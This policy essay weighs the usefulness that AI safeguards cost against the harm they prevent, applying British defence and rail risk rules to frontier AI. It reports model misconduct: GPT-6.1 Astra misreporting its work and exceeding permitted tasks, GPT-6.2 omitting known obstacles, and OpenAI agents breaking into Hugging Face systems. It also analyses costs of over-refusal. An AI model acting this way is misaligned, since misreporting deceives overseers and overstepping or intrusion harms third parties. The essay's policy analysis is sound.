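On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

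When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users lost some improvements. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was also better at writing and less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

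Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. A hypothetical test of 100 tasks shows how to measure the capability lost to caution. A bold version of the model finishes 80 tasks but exceeds its permission in 5 of those, while a cautious version finishes 72 and exceeds its permission in 1 of those. If only tasks finished within permission count, the totals are 75 and 71, so the loss is 4 tasks. The raw totals give a loss of 8 because they include tasks finished by exceeding permission.

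The time lost is easier to estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI announced its decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the release "nearly two months" after the company scrapped the earlier model. Users lost less time than that, because GPT-6.1 was not planned for release until October. Their delay was between 17 and 47 days, depending on which day in October OpenAI would have chosen.

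During the delay people could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement:

loss = number of users × length of delay × extra value of the new model per user

Suppose a million people would each have saved 10 minutes a week by using GPT-6.1 instead of GPT-6. With a five-week delay, they would lose about 830,000 hours in total. If they would have needed 4 of those 10 minutes to check whether the model had reported its work honestly, the loss falls to 500,000 hours. As with Ajax, the loss depends on what the product could actually have done rather than what its makers hoped for.

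Users who waited may have got a better model than the one they missed. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI intends GPT-6.2 Astra to be its most capable model for complex professional projects. But the delay didn't remove every problem of the kind that stopped GPT-6.1. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This comparison doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved GPT-6.1.

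It is harder to estimate how much a pause in training delays users. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks during the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back a larger training run until 28 August. A later pause affected its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reported in November that training had only recently resumed, with the models cut off from the internet. A two-week pause may delay a release by less than two weeks if staff can do other necessary work in the meantime, or by more if they miss a slot on shared computers.

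### What the figures leave out

A false-refusal rate gives every request the same weight. Suppose a system refuses 5 of 1,000 legitimate requests (0.5%). If each refused request was worth £100 to the user and each of the rest was worth £1, the refusals lost £500 of a possible £1,495, or about a third of the value. Such a loss is plausible in security work, where most requests are routine but answering a few could prevent a serious attack.

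Two cases give some evidence of what the restricted cyber work can be worth. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik network equipment. OpenAI says the manufacturer's fixes prevented attacks that the team had already observed. European agencies also reviewed 27 software projects, whose maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. The review also used models from other developers, and OpenAI chose which successes to publicise, so these results can't give the average value of a refused request.

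An analyst could sometimes measure the loss by the extra cost of doing the work another way. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues, according to the TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA summarises. That is about $1,270 per issue. If a maintainer denied access to the AI system had to pay a specialist $5,000 per issue, an invented figure, the lost access would cost about $3,730 per issue. The real cost per flaw would be higher than $1,270 if some of the potential issues turned out to be harmless.

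The loss to a user also depends on the available substitutes. A biologist who gets a refusal from Sonnet 5 might get an answer from Opus 4.8 and lose only a few minutes. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models. Defenders can use downloadable models too, but if those models are weaker, they lose the difference in quality. Other users will hire an expert or abandon the task. The published refusal rates don't show which of these options users chose.

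A chemist who learns that a system refuses a quarter of her questions may also take all of them elsewhere, so its refusals of her questions disappear from the data. In the earlier example, if all the chemists left, the overall false-refusal rate would fall from 0.36% to 0.1%, even though the system had become less useful. A developer could detect this by tracking how many specialists return after a refusal.

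Independent checks are scarce. Anthropic measured its own classifiers, and OpenAI ran the tests in its system card. Both companies have an interest in showing that their safeguards work and take little away from their systems, and both choose which requests to test. They can also make honest mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, almost three weeks after release because it had set up the test wrongly. The *BioFirewall* test came from researchers who had their own screening system to promote, and it covered only one narrow task.

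Outsiders can send harmless test questions to a public product and count the refusals, but they can't see how often it refuses real users in each profession. To measure that, they would need a sample of the developer's refusal records, with private details removed, and specialists to judge whether each request was legitimate. They would also need the product's scores with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can provide.

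## Applying the defence and rail rules to an AI safeguard

Neither the laws written for frontier AI nor AI companies' published safety frameworks appear to apply a gross disproportion test. A developer whose safeguard makes its product less useful therefore has no official rule for deciding when the loss is too great. British defence and rail practice could supply one, although some of its rules depend on conditions that AI companies don't meet.

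### What laws and company frameworks require

A safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies the European Union and California as two jurisdictions whose rules refer to these frameworks.

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the relevant passages of the Code and the Californian law. These provisions don't specify how much usefulness a developer must give up to stay below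 a threshold.

The AI Act also calls for measures "proportionate to the risks" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*), which sounds more like an ordinary balancing test than one weighted towards safety. The 1974 Act's duty to protect people outside the workforce is general, so a court might apply it to a developer working in Britain, but it is unclear how far the duty would cover harm done by someone who misuses a model.

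Most AI companies promise to reduce risk without mentioning how much usefulness they may give up to do it. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it won't deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm. Under that wording, OpenAI could decide that a risk was small enough because a stronger safeguard would drive away too many customers, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

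They couldn't check the calculation either. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expresses the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Without a probability, nobody can calculate B, the safety benefit in the formula C / B > D.

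Anthropic weighs usefulness more openly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms to the world. It also publishes Risk Reports, which must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's comparison of a model's benefits with its harms differs from the gross disproportion test. Imagine a model that is worth £1 billion a year to the world and causes expected harm of £100 million. A safeguard costing £1 million would halve the harm. The model's benefits exceed its harms even without the safeguard, so it passes Anthropic's comparison. Under the British test, the developer would still have to spend the £1 million, because it would prevent £50 million of expected harm. Anthropic's comparison resembles the decision about whether a railway should run at all, and a company could get that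 decision right while leaving out a cheap precaution.

Anthropic has another rule that is closer to British practice. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to match competitors' more effective safety measures if it can introduce them at similar cost. HSE also expects companies to follow good practice, but a British duty holder can't refuse a better measure just because it costs somewhat more.

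### Proposals to borrow from other industries

Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. Developers currently rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because there is little data on AI accidents. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

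Whoever sets a threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing the risk should matter, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues describe that cost as "money, time, or effort", almost the same wording as in the Edwards case. They describe ALARP, combined with an upper limit on the risk, as one way to handle this cost.

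Koessler and colleagues discuss benefits separately. They give the example of maritime regulators, who worked out how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death and measured that benefit by company revenue. They warn that this measure would miss much of what AI might contribute, because a scientific advance may earn its developer very little.

Other researchers have focused on safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start from the Ministry of Defence's definition and assume that a system is unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers use the term without adopting enough of the method. They say a developer should start the safety case when design begins and update it until the system is retired, instead of testing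 a finished model and arguing that nothing went wrong. They recommend ALARP by name, with a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

These proposals do not specify how to count function that users lose because of a safeguard. Applying the defence and rail rules to that loss therefore extends the proposals in a way that the people who made them have not endorsed.

### One safeguard under two accounts

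In this invented example, a filter blocks some requests to an AI system. It costs the developer £20 million a year, including lost subscriptions, and users lose function worth another £200 million. The filter halves the annual chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

The filter therefore prevents an expected 5 deaths a year (10,000 × 0.0005). If the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £2.5 million, the safety benefit is £12.5 million a year.

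Under the rail rule, the developer counts only its own £20 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.6. The defence rule also counts lost function in full, which raises the sacrifice to £220 million and the ratio to 17.6. With a disproportion factor of 3 or even 10, the developer would have to keep the filter under the rail rule but could refuse it under the defence rule.

| Deaths in the accident | Safety benefit per year | Ratio on the rail account | Ratio on the defence account |
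|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £1.25 million | 16 | 176 |
| 10,000 | £12.5 million | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 1 million | £1.25 billion | 0.016 | 0.176 |

If the accident would kill 1,000 people, both ratios are above 10 and the developer could refuse the filter under either account. If it would kill a million, both are far below 1 and the filter is compulsory. So the choice of account changes the outcome only for accidents of intermediate size. With a disproportion factor of 3, these are accidents that would kill between about 5,300 and 58,700 people. With a factor of 10, the range is 1,600 to 17,600.

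The probability also affects whether the choice of account matters. If the death toll stays at 10,000 and the factor at 3, the two accounts give different answers only when the yearly chance of an accident is between about 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 170.

The top of each range is 11 times the bottom, because £220 million is 11 times £20 million. Two competent experts could easily disagree by more than that about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one says 1 in 100 and the other says 1 in 100,000, whether the developer has to install the filter depends on which estimate is used, regardless of the accounting. For smaller and better understood harms, such as fraud, experts' estimates may be close enough for the accounting to matter more.

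The £200 million is also uncertain, since published refusal rates don't show what the refused requests were worth. If users lose only £20 million, the ratio on the defence account falls from 17.6 to 3.2. Given the threefold uncertainty that HSE warns of, a ratio of 17.6 is a convincing reason to refuse the filter if the disproportion factor is 3, but a weak one if it is 10.

A developer could not simply choose the defence rule, because the Ministry of Defence counts lost military capability as its own loss, whereas here the users lose the function. The rail rule, under which a company counts only its own costs, fits the developer better. A government deciding whether to make the filter compulsory for everyone could reasonably consider the full £220 million.

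### The rules that carry over

A rail company can't count revenue lost during a closure if it could have done the work when the line was shut anyway. Similarly, a developer that wants to count a month's delay to a release should show that it couldn't have built the safeguard while the model was still in training. Feakins and colleagues' criticism applies here, because a company that first thinks about safety when the model is finished will face the longest delay. The rule doesn't help with permanent losses, since a filter that wrongly refuses chemists' questions will do so no matter when the developer introduces it.

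**Interim controls.** A developer that discovers a danger can block a whole subject immediately and replace the block with a more precise filter later, but it may need a separate incentive to make the replacement. If the more precise filter gave the same protection as the one in the example, but cost the developer £40 million a year and users £20 million, the total cost would fall from £220 million to £60 million. A safety duty wouldn't require the developer to switch, because spending the extra £20 million would not improve safety. Competition for customers might persuade it to, or a government could require developers to measure and reduce wrongful refusals.

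Under the military rule, a developer that wanted to release a function before its safeguards were ready would have to say who needs it, for what purpose, and which uses are excluded. An outsider could check a need such as "vetted teams repairing this flaw in hospital software until the patch is installed", but "advancing science" would justify almost any release. Current frameworks are closer to the second example. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

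In the example, 5 deaths are expected for each year without the filter, so a three-month wait means 1.25 expected deaths and a two-year wait means 10. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmaps contain goals for improving its safeguards, and the company promises to grade its progress in public. But it describes the goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from running a model. In defence, missing the date for a permanent fix means that the risk is no longer ALARP. An AI company could copy this by letting permission for an early release expire on the date promised for the safeguard.

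**A named person accepts the risk.** In military aviation, the most senior people decide whether to accept the most serious risks. By that principle, a product manager might accept the risk of a clumsy answer, but only the chief executive could accept a risk of mass death, and someone outside the company should also have to agree. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

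Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This power makes the evidence more reliable, but it doesn't let the Trust refuse the risk.

**Evidence for displacement.** A filter that blocks attackers may also stop defenders from finding flaws before criminals exploit them. If that caused one extra death a year, the filter would prevent a net 4 deaths instead of 5. The safety benefit would fall to £10 million and the ratio on the rail account would rise from 1.6 to 2. The developer would need to know how many defenders lost the tool, what they used instead, which flaws stayed open as a result, and how often attackers used those flaws to hurt people. The developer would also have to exclude those deaths from the £200 million in lost function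 to avoid counting them twice.

### Testing the analogy

Military capability belongs to the state, which uses it on the public's behalf and answers to Parliament for the result. An AI developer sells capability to customers and answers mainly to its owners. When the ministry says that a slower vehicle would weaken the country's defence, it is at least responsible for that defence, whereas a company that says a filter would slow medical research is speaking for patients who never chose it to represent them.

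The best reply is that the public suffers the loss, whoever reports it. If a safeguard delays a useful drug, patients are worse off even if the developer mentions them only to protect its profits. This is a good reason to count the loss, but the government should do it, not the developer. A health ministry could judge what the research is worth and, if necessary, arrange supervised access for hospitals. The developer could supply evidence without deciding how much weight it deserves.

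Soldiers accept some danger as part of their job, and rail passengers choose to travel. But the victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have used the system, and might live in a country whose government had no part in the decision about the safeguard.

But British safety law has never depended on consent. It also protects people who live near a chemical plant and get no benefit from it. Because they are in a weaker position, HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers, and it has suggested a disproportion factor of 10 for high risks to the public. A regulator could do the same for AI. In the example, raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases the most the developer might have to spend from £37.5 million to £125 million a year.

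This answers the objection only for people the regulator represents. A British regulator can count foreign deaths at full value, but foreigners can't vote out the government that appointed it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds, and that public consultation can help. Governments would presumably have to agree on a limit for a risk that crosses borders.

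The VPF is meant for small reductions in risk, but it may still apply to the 10,000-death accident. If the victims could be anyone in a population of 70 million, the filter reduces each person's yearly risk by only about 1 in 14 million.

The calculation stops working for the largest catastrophes. If the accident would kill all 8 billion people, the filter would prevent 4 million expected deaths a year, worth £10 trillion at the same VPF. That is about a tenth of the world's yearly output, before applying any disproportion factor. People who would pay a little to avoid a tiny risk can't all pay proportionally more to avoid an enormous one. The calculation also leaves out the loss of every future generation.

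Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction could make the risk look infinitely severe, and suggest that ALARP makes this more manageable. It can do so only if someone gives extinction a finite value. Otherwise, any safeguard that reduced the risk at all would have infinite benefit, no sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to adopt it.

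A better solution is to set a limit on the risk before comparing any costs, as HSE does with its unacceptable region. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances, which treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. Without the filter, the AI accident considered here has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. The filter lowers that chance to 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the limit. A developer subject to that limit would have to install the filter whatever it cost, and then reduce the risk further or withdraw the system. The ratios in the table would matter only once the risk was tolerable.

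Choosing the limit is difficult. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite. Buhl and colleagues use 1 in 10 million as an illustration. Some regulators are stricter about larger accidents than the VPF implies. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

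The function that a safeguard removes may itself be the hazard. A filter that stops a model from writing a working cyberattack removes something an attacker would value, and that loss should not count as a sacrifice. But defenders may want the same code to test their own systems, so the filter also removes a legitimate use.

Railways have a similar problem because passengers pay for speed, which also makes derailments deadly. An analyst can separately count lost fares as a cost and lives saved as a benefit. For AI, the £200 million should include only legitimate uses, and giving vetted defenders access could reduce it further.

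Some hazards come from the same capability that makes a model valuable. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at the point where its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or where AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. A safeguard that slowed such a model's research would remove much of the reason for building it. HSE's exception for a design that is essential to a business might let the developer keep the model's speed, but the developer would still have to make the model as safe as reasonably practicable. If what remained were still unacceptable, the model's usefulness wouldn't justify the risk unless the regulator accepted that there were exceptional reasons.

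### Competition as an operational imperative

An army can sometimes keep a dangerous vehicle in service because soldiers need it to face an enemy. AI developers have begun to make a similar argument, with rival developers in place of the enemy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI, whose first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

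Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its commitments depend on competitors doing the same.

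OpenAI made a narrower exception in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The argument is strongest when a pause would send users to a more dangerous system. Suppose a careful developer's model creates half as much risk per user as its rival's. If the careful developer pauses, 60% of its users switch to the rival and the rest use neither, the risk from that group rises to 1.2 times its old level. If only 40% switch, it falls to 0.8 times. The pause increases the immediate danger only if more than half of them switch. This calculation leaves out the effect on safety research, which could matter more over several years, but a company that relied on that effect would need evidence for it too.

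Competition can also weaken the case for a safeguard under the ordinary test. Suppose half the attackers blocked by the filter in the example would get the same help from a rival's model. The filter would then prevent 2.5 deaths a year instead of 5, and the ratio on the rail account would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. With a factor of 3, the developer could refuse the filter.

The rival could make the same calculation and decide against installing its own filter. But if both companies installed one, attackers couldn't avoid a filter by switching to the other company, each filter would prevent 5 deaths, and both ratios would return to 1.6. Koessler and colleagues warn about this situation, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and think this could weaken standards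 across the industry.

British safety law avoids the trap by applying the same duty to every firm. A factory owner can't leave a machine unguarded because a competitor does, or because the firm can't afford the guard. Competition between companies in one country is therefore a reason to regulate all of them. Anthropic largely agrees, since it thinks independent bodies should decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

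Until such a body exists, a developer might still claim an exception, which should be limited by conditions like the military's. The developer would have to identify a rival system that people can already use, and show that its own release would reduce the total risk. It would have to apply every interim control it reasonably could and leave out any dangerous function that the rival's system lacks. The exception would end on a fixed date, or earlier if the rival withdrew its system. Someone who didn't profit from the release would have to approve the exception.

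A general fear of falling behind meets none of these conditions. It has no end date, and the company that benefits from the exception also decides whether the fear is justified. Competition also does not make every pause impossible, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous for cybersecurity as reasons for the pause. But a company can survive a two-week pause much more easily than a year-long one.

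Foreign competition is harder to dismiss, because a national regulator can't impose the same duty on a laboratory abroad. If a hostile state were about to gain a dangerous AI capability, a government might have a military need for a domestic system not yet safe enough for ordinary use. That would be an operational imperative in the original sense, and a minister would have to declare it and answer for it. It might justify giving the armed forces restricted access to the system, but not selling it to the public.
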